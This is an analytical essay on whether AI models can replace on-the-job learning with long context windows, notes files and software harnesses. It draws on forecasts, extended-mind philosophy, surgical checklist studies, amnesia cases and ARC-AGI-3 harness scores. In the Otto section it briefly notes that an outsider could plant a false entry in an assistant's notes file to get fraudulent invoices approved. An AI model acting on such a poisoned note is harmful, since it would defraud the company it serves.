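In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had said that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar work within five years. In December, Patel wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five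 to ten years.

By November 2026 he expected much faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. Such a system would presumably have to learn on the job, so the 2032 date is in effect now earlier too.

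He now expects AI systems to take over AI research itself, though not because he decided that notes are good enough. He was persuaded by results in mathematics, where models have settled long-standing problems with little sign that they can ask deep new questions. He thinks AI research suits them in the same way, since researchers can measure whether a change made a model better.

This reverses a position Patel took eleven months earlier, in December, when he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. The *AI 2027* commenter had told him in June 2025 that automated research would bring continual learning forward by years, and Patel now largely agrees on that point.

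He has not done so on jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), eleven days after the essay, Patel said that the learning abilities models lack do impair their productivity, and that GPT-6, despite its mathematical ability, "can't be my video editor". His team does automate some of the work around editing. According to a sponsor's message accompanying *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), whenever the editor posts a rough cut, an agent called Grok Bot opens the transcript and finds the exact moments that Patel's notes refer to. The message is an advertisement, and matching notes to a transcript is much easier than knowing what makes a good cut.

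## The view that long context, notes and documentation are enough

Patel's critics mostly accept that a model with a notes file doesn't learn a job the way his video editor did, but they think it could still do the job.

### Aircraft and birds

Nathan Lambert, who works at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered Patel's June 2025 post with *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks Patel is wrong to want language models to be more like people. He compares the industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are trying to turn the Wright brothers' machine into a Boeing 737 as fast as they can. He thinks models reason, though not as humans do, and expects that AI systems will learn continually in their own way too.

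He expects this to come from more context, more computing power and better tools. In what appears to be his reply to a reader on Interconnects, he writes that "we don't actually have to update the weights" because models can already learn in context. He also doubts that AI has to be a drop-in replacement for an employee, since people may prefer systems that help them with their own work.

The comparison with aircraft shows that different mechanisms can produce the same result, but it can't show that giving a model notes will do so. The Wrights' machine had already flown when engineers began improving it, whereas Patel denies that a model with notes has even begun to learn a job. Airliners also can't land on a branch, as birds can, but this rarely matters because we built runways. A company could similarly accommodate AI by recording its clerks' decisions and writing down their rules, but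 the company would then be doing part of the work.

Another reader brought up the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, until general methods that learn from more computation overtake them. A search system added to a model could be overtaken in the same way. Lambert, who again appears to be the one replying, conceded that his proposal goes against the lesson in some ways and that what Patel wants would be a better AI, but asked whether that matters if such an AI is 20 years away. The case for notes therefore depends partly on a forecast of how long the alternative will take.

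### What a model knows before it starts

Dario Amodei expects continual learning to be solved much sooner. Transformer reports that in August 2025 he said it looked less difficult than people think, and in February 2026 he told Patel there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He also said that most of AI's economic effect doesn't depend on solving it.

Amodei argues that models already learn in two ways. Training gives them broader knowledge than any person has, so they have less left to learn when they start a job. In-context learning supplies some of the rest. He describes it as like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thinks the two together may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he is confident that they are enough for trillions of dollars in revenue.

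Amodei's main evidence is programming. He said customers seldom complain that Claude lacks the familiarity of someone who has worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is a store of memory outside the model. Amodei thought this supported his view, because if a model can read the codebase and then do what a new employee needs six months to learn, the context window has replaced those six months of learning.

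In this exchange both men have a point, and the open question is how many other jobs leave such a complete record.

An accounts department keeps its old invoices with the decisions on them, which a model could read. For video editing, Amodei suggested that a model could study the history of past edits, watch earlier interviews, read what viewers say online and ask the staff questions. He guessed, at roughly even odds, that in one to three years AI would match an editor with six months' experience, and he named unreliable computer use as one obstacle. Amodei sells the product, and customers' impressions can mislead. Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done.

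### How much experience fits in the window

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggested in a 2025 essay that a model with a context window of 10 billion tokens could keep months of work in the window and learn from it there. Epoch AI assumed a screen recording of two frames a second at 250 tokens a frame, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, 1 million tokens cover about 33 minutes of recording, and 10 billion cover nearly eight months.

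The months in Epoch's figure are months of recording day and night. Someone who works 40 hours a week would need more than two and a half years to fill the same context window, so six months on the job takes up much less of it than the figure suggests. Text takes up even less. Epoch assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000.

| Record of six months' work (40-hour weeks) | Rate | Tokens |
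|---|---|---|
| Words taken in, at Patel's rate | 2,000 words an hour | 2.8 million |
| Reading and thoughts, at Epoch's rate | 90,000 tokens a day | 12 million |
| Screen recording, at Epoch's rate | 500 tokens a second | 1.9 billion |

The text would fill three to twelve of today's million-token windows, and the screen recording would fill about 1,900. The argument is therefore far stronger for jobs that people do in writing. The middle row also includes the worker's thoughts, which no employer has on file.

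Epoch wrote that context windows had been growing thirtyfold each year, a pace that would turn 1 million tokens into 10 billion in under three years. That pace hasn't continued. Anthropic's recent models have 1-million-token windows, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was Epoch's example of a long window. Amodei told Patel that longer windows need only engineering, namely training models on longer material and fitting the cache of intermediate results in the hardware. But cost can still keep a longer window off the market. According to Epoch, Google withheld a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive.

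Epoch also concedes that models can become incoherent well before the context window is full, and suggests more reinforcement learning as one way to prevent this. It acknowledges that a text summary loses some tacit knowledge, and proposes, among other things, letting a model use idle time to work through its recent experience and store what it learns more efficiently. This is close to having the model write notes.

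### Notes for a successor

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post from early 2026, sets out how this could work if nobody finds a good way to update weights during use. The procedure is short:

1. The model does a task, with everything it gathers along the way in its context window.
2. When it finishes, it writes a few brief *memories* that every later session should see, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German".
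3. It also writes detailed *documentation* of what it did and learned, and saves this to disk.
4. The next session starts with the memories in its window and opens the documentation when it needs to.

Coding agents already do this, with mixed results. The post attributes these results to the difficulty of writing a good note. The model has to separate information it gained in the session from information it already had, then predict how a fresh copy will respond to the note. Reading notes also takes skill. The post reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up a note about apples when it was irrelevant to the conversation.

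Developers could train both skills. Instead of scoring a model on one task, they would let it write notes, give the notes to new copies, and score the copies on further tasks. In slightly tidied notation, the reward is

$$R = f(r_1, \ldots, r_n) - g(\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n, L),$$

where *r* is each copy's score, *ℓ* is the length of its memories and *L* is the size of the context window. The author's rough guess at a good mixture is 89% similar tasks, 10% unrelated ones and 1% exact repeats. A note about the 6% surcharge limit would earn its reward on the next haulage invoice. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to leave surcharges out of a translation.

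The author hadn't tested any of this, calls the training method a sketch, and acknowledges that it might produce notes too dense for people to read. Developers also need some way to score the later tasks, which is easy for an invoice but hard for a podcast edit, so the method would help least with the kind of work Patel has in mind.

### Fifty days

The post estimates how long a model could go on adding memories before they no longer fit. Let *W* be the context window, *T* the space a task needs, *k* the number of tasks a day and *m* the tokens of new memories per task. The number of days is

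$$D = \frac{W - T}{k\,m} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50.$$

If the model writes only 1,000 tokens a day, the same space lasts 500 days. The author says the numbers are made up to show how much room there is, so how the answer changes with them is more informative than the answer itself. Halving the notes doubles the time. Doubling the window triples it, from 50 days to 150, because the task takes no more space than before. But if each task needs 900,000 tokens, the model runs out of room in ten days.

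The formula also assumes that the model works as well with half its window full of notes as it does with none. This is doubtful, because recall gets worse as the window fills. By the fiftieth day, every task would start with almost 500,000 tokens of memories, most of them unrelated to that task.

Existing products set much smaller limits. Claude Code limits its index file to 25 kilobytes, or roughly 6,000 tokens. At the post's rate, six tasks would fill it before the end of the first day. This limit is workable because the detail can go in other files, and the post likewise expects most memories to be pointers to fuller documents. In that case, the model probably won't run out of context window. Its success will depend on whether it looks things up when it should, which the arithmetic doesn't measure.

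### Chess from a notes file

*Prosaic Continual Learning* distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, and claims only that notes provide the information. Readers discussing the post focused on that difference. One argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window, but can't become a world-class player by studying about as much material there as a human champion uses. The author replied that Claude can learn a made-up game from written rules and examples and play it, if not very well, and that the next copy should play better if Claude wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them.

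Getting better is far from becoming world-class, and the reader's point about chess looks right. A comment on another post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, offers a general reason. Inference from context can only choose among hypotheses the model can consider, so a bigger context window doesn't help if the right one lies far outside them.

Processing most invoices isn't like playing chess. The reader's more worrying examples were a new theory that a research team is still developing, and practical skills that a model can't apply just by looking up notes. Neither side measured how well a model can do with notes in such cases. Someone could test this by inventing a game, letting a model keep notes over several hundred matches, and checking whether it stops improving at a lower level than a copy trained on the same matches.

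### Handing the notes to the next model

According to the post, gains in intelligence arrive with the next model. Suppose Claude 5 fills its space for notes in 50 days, and the developer then releases Claude 5.1. The new model inherits the notes and compresses them. It may understand terser notes, already know some of what they contain, or be better at finding things in the documentation. The post suggests that these improvements and a somewhat longer context window could make room for another 50 days of notes, and that each later release could do the same.

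How much longer the window has to be depends on the compression. If the model adds *g* tokens of notes a day, a new version arrives every *R* days, and each version shrinks the inherited notes to a fraction *c* of their length, the notes level off at a peak of

$$M = \frac{gR}{1 - c}.$$

If the context grows by the post's 10,000 tokens a day, a new model comes out every 50 days, and each model halves what it inherits, the total peaks at 1 million tokens. Adding 500,000 for the task brings this to 1.5 million, and a window of that size would be enough indefinitely. This requirement is modest, which counts in the post's favour.

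The drawback is that old lessons keep shrinking. After seven releases, or about a year, the 500,000 tokens from the first 50 days would be down to about 4,000. That does no harm if most of what was lost was repetitive or is still in the documentation, but it could do a lot of harm if it included how to handle a supplier whose odd invoice comes once a year, and nothing in the remaining notes prompts the model to look.

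Notes are easier to move to a new model than customised weights. A company that has trained its own version of a model has to repeat the training when a better one comes out, but it can give the new model its notes on the first day. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, says that once models really learn on the job, switching provider will be like firing an experienced employee and hiring an intern. He also estimates that a provider needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run one set of weights efficiently, so fully personal weights could require over a hundred times as much computing power to do the same work for a single user. Small customers might therefore stay with notes even after researchers solve continual learning. Engram, a start-up featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, is betting that teams will prefer to have their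 knowledge in the weights.

### A new model every hour

In a footnote to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the author says they think the process would be functionally identical to continual learning if the 50 days between releases shrank to a day or an hour and the notes became ever denser. The footnote also describes another hypothetical route to the same result, in which a model keeps new information in a short-term store, and every hour the developer trains the relevant lessons into a copy and swaps it in.

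The hourly training scheme puts the clerks' corrections into the model's weights. In the notes scheme, the developer trains each new model on other material, so the 6% rule stays in the notes no matter how often new models appear. The two schemes would behave alike only if dense notes could do everything that trained weights can, which is the point in dispute.

One reader said the gap closes by itself when people publish their documentation on the open web, since they can expect AI companies to collect it and train later models on it. Few companies would publish their accounts, though, and another reader objected that businesses won't let developers train on their internal work. The author answered that notes never have to enter training. This makes notes attractive for confidential work, but the company's own lessons would then never get into the model's weights, even if a new model were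 released every hour.

So the post concedes that weights must change, but only for general ability and only when the developer releases a new model, not for what one company teaches its assistant. Hourly releases would require small updates that don't cause catastrophic forgetting, because no developer could retrain a large model from scratch every hour. The post would then have to give up its starting assumption that nobody can make such updates well.

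### One skill at a time

A general solution may not be necessary. Brandon Wilson uses the term "Schleppy AGI", from the word for a tedious chore, for the possibility that building skills into AI one by one is laborious but sufficient. A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly gave the example of a legal AI company that could fine-tune a model for law, then for each country's law, then for a large firm, and finally for individual departments, leaving long context and retrieval to cover the rest. The reader thought companies rarely do this now because a better general model soon makes the effort pointless. The reader guessed that this approach could displace more than a quarter of current jobs even if progress stalled, while Patel had guessed less than a quarter.

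The obvious difficulty is Patel's biologist, who makes a hundred or so small judgements a day. Suppose building one skill costs $50,000 and saves each person who uses it $500 a year. The skill pays for itself within a year if a hundred people use it, but takes twenty years if only a laboratory of five does. Developers would therefore cover the common skills first and leave the local ones to people, and a job that consists mostly of local skills would hardly change.

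The result depends heavily on the cost. If AI agents could collect the examples, run the training and check the outcome for $500, the laboratory would recover its money in under three months. Speed also matters, because a skill that takes six months to build is of little use to a laboratory that changes its staining method every spring. If the agents also identified the missing skill themselves, the whole system would be learning on the job, with separate training runs serving the role of a person's practice.

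## What human reliance on notes, checklists and institutions shows

People rarely work unaided either. Surgical teams use checklists, navigators use charts, and accounts clerks can look up old invoices. We still say a surgeon can operate even if a nurse reads out a list first. If people get credit for work they do with such help, it seems unfair to withhold it from an AI system that uses a notes file.

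The argument from human reliance on aids has two conclusions, which need separate evidence. The first is that an ability someone exercises with aids is still an ability. The second is that aids can replace learning, so that a model with fixed weights and good notes could do what a person can do after six months in a job. A surgeon who uses a checklist is good evidence for the first conclusion but poor evidence for the second, because she trained for years before she used one.

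### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that some of the things people use are literally parts of their minds, which is a stronger claim than that aided ability counts. They say that if we would readily call a process thinking if it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. Tetris players, for instance, have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits.

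In the paper's best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes what he needs to know. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides him just as her memory guides her. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. Twin Otto goes to 51st Street, so they conclude that he has a different belief.

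AI systems commonly differ in the way Otto and Twin Otto do, only in their notes. Two companies can run the same model weights with different notes files, one giving a surcharge limit of 6% and the other 4%, so their assistants will treat a 5% surcharge differently. On Clark and Chalmers's view, these assistants have different beliefs, if they have beliefs at all.

Clark and Chalmers think what matters is whether a resource is there when someone needs it. An engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt can count on it about as much as on his memory, which also fails him when he is drunk or asleep. One could object that a person's real abilities are the ones he can take anywhere, a picture Clark and Chalmers call the Naked Mind. They grant that these portable abilities are of interest in their own right, and Hendrycks and colleagues test something close to them by switching off a model's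 tools.

The example of Otto's notebook concerns beliefs, such as where a museum is. It doesn't suggest that he could learn a skill such as playing the piano from the notebook.

### Would a notes file qualify?

Clark and Chalmers don't think every notebook is part of its owner's mind. They list four features that make Otto's a clear case.

Otto, in Clark and Chalmers's example, rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant. Claude Code's index file meets this condition well because it loads automatically, but the detailed files meet it less well because the model has to decide to open them. According to Clark and Chalmers, someone who often answers "I don't know" without checking his personal organiser has a weaker claim to believe what is in it. The same is true of an assistant that questions a surcharge without opening its file on haulage firms.

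Otto can also get at the information easily. Slow access need not matter, since Clark and Chalmers would still credit a woman with a belief if her memory worked inefficiently. They would hesitate if she had to struggle to remember and got mixed results. A model can easily open a named file, but finding the right case among ten thousand old invoices with a poor search tool may be closer to her struggle.

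Otto accepts what he reads without question. A model may not, and it makes sense to train it to be wary, because an outsider who slipped a false entry into the file could get fraudulent invoices approved. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, but leave the question open. Under their condition that notes be accepted automatically, making an assistant more careful about its notes makes the notes less like a memory.

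The final condition is that the entry is there because Otto consciously accepted it at some point. Clark and Chalmers are unsure that this is necessary, and it is unclear what conscious acceptance would mean for a model. If we drop "consciously", a note that the model wrote after a clerk's correction passes, but one that an engineer typed or an earlier model left behind fails. That seems a bad result, because two identical files that lead to the same decisions would count differently depending on who wrote them.

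A short index file that the harness always loads is a good candidate for counting as part of the system's memory, while a large archive is a weak one. In either case, the credit belongs to the weights and the file together. Clark and Chalmers similarly regard Otto as a combination of a body and a notebook.

### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa reject the whole approach in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They open with a joke in which someone asks why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and is told that it was coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a close and reliable connection to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinking, just as the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle but aren't part of it. They call assuming otherwise the *coupling-constitution fallacy*.

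They think that whether something belongs to a mind depends on what goes on inside it. They propose that thinking must involve content that doesn't come from convention. The words "53rd Street" refer to a street because English speakers use them that way. A firing pattern in Inga's brain can't get its meaning by agreement, because nobody can pick out the pattern to give it one. They add that brains follow regularities that notebooks and gadgets don't, such as the laws of how people form and recall memories.

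Adams and Aizawa were writing about pencils and DVD players, but their test also distinguishes a language model's weights from its notes file. Training set the weights, and nobody assigned a meaning to any one of them, whereas the notes are in ordinary English. In this respect, the weights resemble Inga's brain more than Otto's notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues could use this distinction to explain why they give a model no credit for its files.

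Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that he never claimed a pencil or a notebook thinks. A single nerve cell in the visual part of a monkey's brain doesn't think either, but it belongs to an animal that does. The question is which parts belong to the system, and it is hard to see how to settle that without looking at how the parts connect. This answers the charge of fallacy but doesn't prove that the notebook belongs to Otto's mind. For that, Clark and Chalmers rely mainly on the claim that treating the notebook as part of his mind explains what he does more simply.

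Adams (a different Adams) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also think the main argument avoids the fallacy, but they add that the system as a whole has to take responsibility for what its activity means. The invoice assistant comes closer to meeting this requirement if it notices and corrects a wrong rule in its file than if a clerk has to check the file every month.

Forecasters don't need to settle most of this dispute. Adams and Aizawa don't deny that Otto gets to the museum. If the milestone is applying a company's rules months after learning them, a model with a good file might reach it whether or not the file is part of a mind.

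### Finding a ship's position

Some abilities belong to a group. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the navigation team of a US Navy ship tracked its position as it moved in and out of harbour. Sailors on each side of the ship took bearings on landmarks and reported them by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position, and the team repeated the cycle every few minutes. No single sailor worked out the position, so Hutchins attributed the calculation to the team together with its instruments and charts.

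When the gyrocompass failed on one trip, the team had to add four numbers to get a true bearing: the landmark's direction relative to the bow, the compass heading, a correction for the ship's magnetism, and another for the difference between magnetic and true north. After a confused start, the sailors settled into a stable way of dividing the arithmetic. Nobody had designed this arrangement, and Hutchins argued that the team as a whole arrived at it before any individual member recognized it.

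This is a good reason to judge a model and its harness together, because a system can evidently have, and even acquire, an ability that none of its parts has. But the crew's ability to navigate is little evidence of whether the plotter could navigate alone. And if the clerks still deal with every odd invoice, they are part of the system being credited.

The case gives much weaker support to the idea of doing without learning. The sailors could reorganise the work because each of them adjusted to what the others were doing. They also learned their jobs by moving from one post to the next, so a plotter had usually taken bearings himself and could spot a bad one. The institution outlasted any sailor's service partly because it kept training new sailors.

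### What a checklist does for a surgeon

Several studies have measured the effect of one written aid, the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after staff began using the list. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals, which had adopted checklists because the province planned to publish how often they used them. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues) reported a randomised trial in which groups started using the list one after another, in random order. The table gives the results, using the figures Haugen (2018) later presented for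 the randomised trial.

| Study | Hospitals | Operations | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8, in eight countries | 7,688 | 11.0%, 7.0% | 1.5%, 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101, in Ontario | 215,711 | 3.86%, 3.82% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2, in Norway | About 5,300 | 19.9%, 12.4% | 1.6%, 1.0% |

Chance could explain the changes in Ontario and the fall in deaths in Norway. The Ontario study is by far the largest, and its margin of error is consistent with a reduction of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three analyses that pooled the available studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but the paper rated confidence in them as critically low,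 and most of the underlying studies were observational.

The disagreement may come from how hospitals used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the province required no team training, and staff can complete a form without anyone listening. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. They also suggest that people in the earlier study may have performed better because they knew researchers were watching.

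The list's 19 items include confirming the patient's name, giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut, and counting the sponges afterwards. None of them explains how to operate, so an untrained person with the list could check that the right patient was on the table but could not do the surgery. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. The list helped trained people do what they already knew they should. Staff presumably knew about antibiotics, for example, but gave them properly in only 56% of cases before the list, compared with 83% after it.

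Even that may not be the whole explanation. At one of the eight hospitals, staff completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the list was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The drop may have come from the discussions that accompanied the list, or from something other than the list.

A model has had a lot of training too, so a checklist could help it in the same way, by catching steps it has learned but sometimes omits. One line of text could also supply the 6% surcharge limit, because that rule is short and exact. The surgical studies have no bearing on whether a longer document could give a model a skill it lacks.

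### Living by notes

The closest human case to a model with fixed weights is someone with severe *anterograde amnesia*, who can no longer form lasting memories of events. In the best-known case, a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy in 1953 removed parts of both temporal lobes. Molaison could still hold a conversation, but he forgot it soon after his attention moved elsewhere.

Notes can restore much of ordinary life. The neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson and her colleagues described a patient, J.C., a law student who became severely amnesic after a brain haemorrhage. Over about ten years, he developed a system of alarms, voice recordings and written notes to keep track of what he had done and what he had to do next. He lived alone and supported himself, but he did not return to law. He could use notes to remember an appointment, but becoming a lawyer takes much more than that.

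Amnesia also leaves some kinds of learning intact. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked Molaison to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although he didn't remember doing the task before. Elizabeth Glisky and Daniel Schacter trained an amnesic woman, H.D., to do a real data-entry job, copying coded information from company documents into a computer. The training was long and broke the work into small steps, but she eventually worked about as fast as experienced employees. Knowledge that amnesic people gain this way tends to be rigid. In related experiments, they often couldn't answer a question they had learned to answer if its wording changed.

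H.D.'s job is similar to processing invoices, and she learned it through changes in her brain. A model with fixed weights can't learn this way. Fine-tuning is closer to how H.D. learned, since in both cases someone else has to design the exercises and the result can be narrow.

However, a model can process a whole file at once and compare its first page with its last, while Molaison could keep only a little in mind at a time. Notes are therefore probably more useful to AI than amnesia suggests. Amnesia is still good evidence that remembering what happened and getting better at something are separate abilities, and that notes mainly replace remembering.

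### What people don't write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the standard explanation of why documents can't capture everything people know. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." We can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but can't say how. In an earlier book, he pointed out that a cyclist keeps his balance by steering into each fall. For a given lean, the tightness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it doesn't stop a beginner from falling off.

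Polanyi also discussed a case that supports the defenders of notes. A witness who can't describe a face can often pick out the right nose and mouth from a police collection of pictures, which the police can combine into a fair likeness. The witness has passed on something he couldn't put into words. Giving a model several thousand past decisions works in much the same way. Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge remained, because the witness still can't say how he matched the pictures to his memory, but the police don't need to know that to use the likeness.

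Even experts can find documents insufficient. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins visited laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded using published articles alone, and that the successful ones had all been in contact with people who had already built one. The researchers were trained physicists, so a lack of general education can't have been the problem.

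The United States similarly lost the ability to make a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank. In 2009, government auditors reported that the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. Better records would have helped, but perhaps not enough. When engineers rebuilt the process, the product didn't come out right until they discovered that the old version had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original workers had apparently never known it mattered, so they couldn't have written it down.

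Statistical studies give mixed evidence on whether staff turnover harms organizations. Linda Argote and colleagues (1990) estimated that an American shipyard in the Second World War that stopped building would have kept only about 3% of its production know-how after a year, but found no clear sign that turnover caused the loss. Peter Thompson later reanalyzed the data and found a much slower loss. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman (2008) found that turnover hurt performance at the stores of a large American retail chain, but did little harm in stores that followed set procedures closely. Written procedures seem able to stand in for experienced staff when the work is routine.

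### Where models differ from people

These human cases are good evidence that aided ability counts, provided the credit goes to the person or team together with the aids. They don't show that aids can replace learning. The surgeons had already learned, the sailors kept learning, and J.C. used his notes for things that other people remember rather than for new skills. Nor do the cases show that notes can't replace learning for AI, because some of the limits in them are human ones.

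Reading speed is the most obvious difference between people and models. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 52 hours to read a million tokens, which is more than a working week. J.C. could never have reread all his records before each decision. A model can read that much in minutes, so it can use the records themselves where a person would need a summary. Faster reading doesn't help when the records leave something out, as they did with the Fogbank impurity.

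Another advantage is that notes can be copied. Each new surgeon takes years to train and eventually retires, but a company can give one notes file to a thousand assistants at once and keep using it.

On the other hand, a company that relies on such assistants resembles an office where the entire staff is replaced each morning by equally well-educated strangers who read the files. No human organisation works like this, so there is no direct evidence of how well it could do. Ton and Huckman's results suggest that the arrangement would suit a shop with fixed procedures better than a laboratory still working out its methods.

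Copying also spreads mistakes. Hutchins's plotter could catch a bad bearing because he had his own experience to compare it with. In an accounts department, one clerk may remember that the limit was 6% when another has written 16%. A thousand assistants with the same weights and the same incorrect file would probably approve the same overcharges until someone outside the system noticed.

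## How credit divides between a model and the software around it

A model and its harness can share an ability, just as a ship's crew can navigate together although no single sailor works out the position. But a forecaster tracking progress in models still needs to know how much of a result would remain if the harness changed. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another.

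### Scoring a game by the number of moves

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, released the games in March 2026. Each shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by pressing keys or clicking on cells and seeing what changes. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation keeps 55 *semi-private* games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its own competition.

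By the foundation's definition, an AGI could learn any skill that people can learn, and would be just as efficient at learning it. The paper that introduced the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), therefore scores players on how few actions they need. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

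An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the official test stops it there. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the player finished.

Ten people try each game, and the baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level. It leaves out people who got stuck, so it doesn't represent the average person. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

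Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length or simulate the game in code without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needed. Better software can reduce that amount by helping the model use its earlier observations.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI released before Astra, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. This surprised the company, because Sol had already finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

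Sol reasons privately in text before it replies. After every move, the harness deleted this reasoning and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move, and in a long game it lost the record of the early moves.

OpenAI changed two settings to match ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. It kept Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. With the same weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. An average tester scored 48%, so Sol looks far below average with the first harness but fairly close to it with the second.

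The company was testing its own model, but François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation and designed the games, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he would still bar harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings that every customer can use. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but found that acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

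The comparison in The Decoder's headline doesn't hold up, though, because the two models played different games with different harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with the official harness, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's harness. Sol's official scores were 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, so changing the games alone can make a large difference.

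### Astra on two harnesses

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with two kinds of software. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the official one the *Standard harness*. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the company's own features for managing context, which for Astra means preserving its private reasoning and compacting long conversations. *Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. All scores below are for the semi-private games.

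| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

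Astra's worst score with the Adapter was 34 points above its best score without it. The Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize found that, for the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. The Adapter column is therefore not enough to conclude that high effort beats maximum effort.

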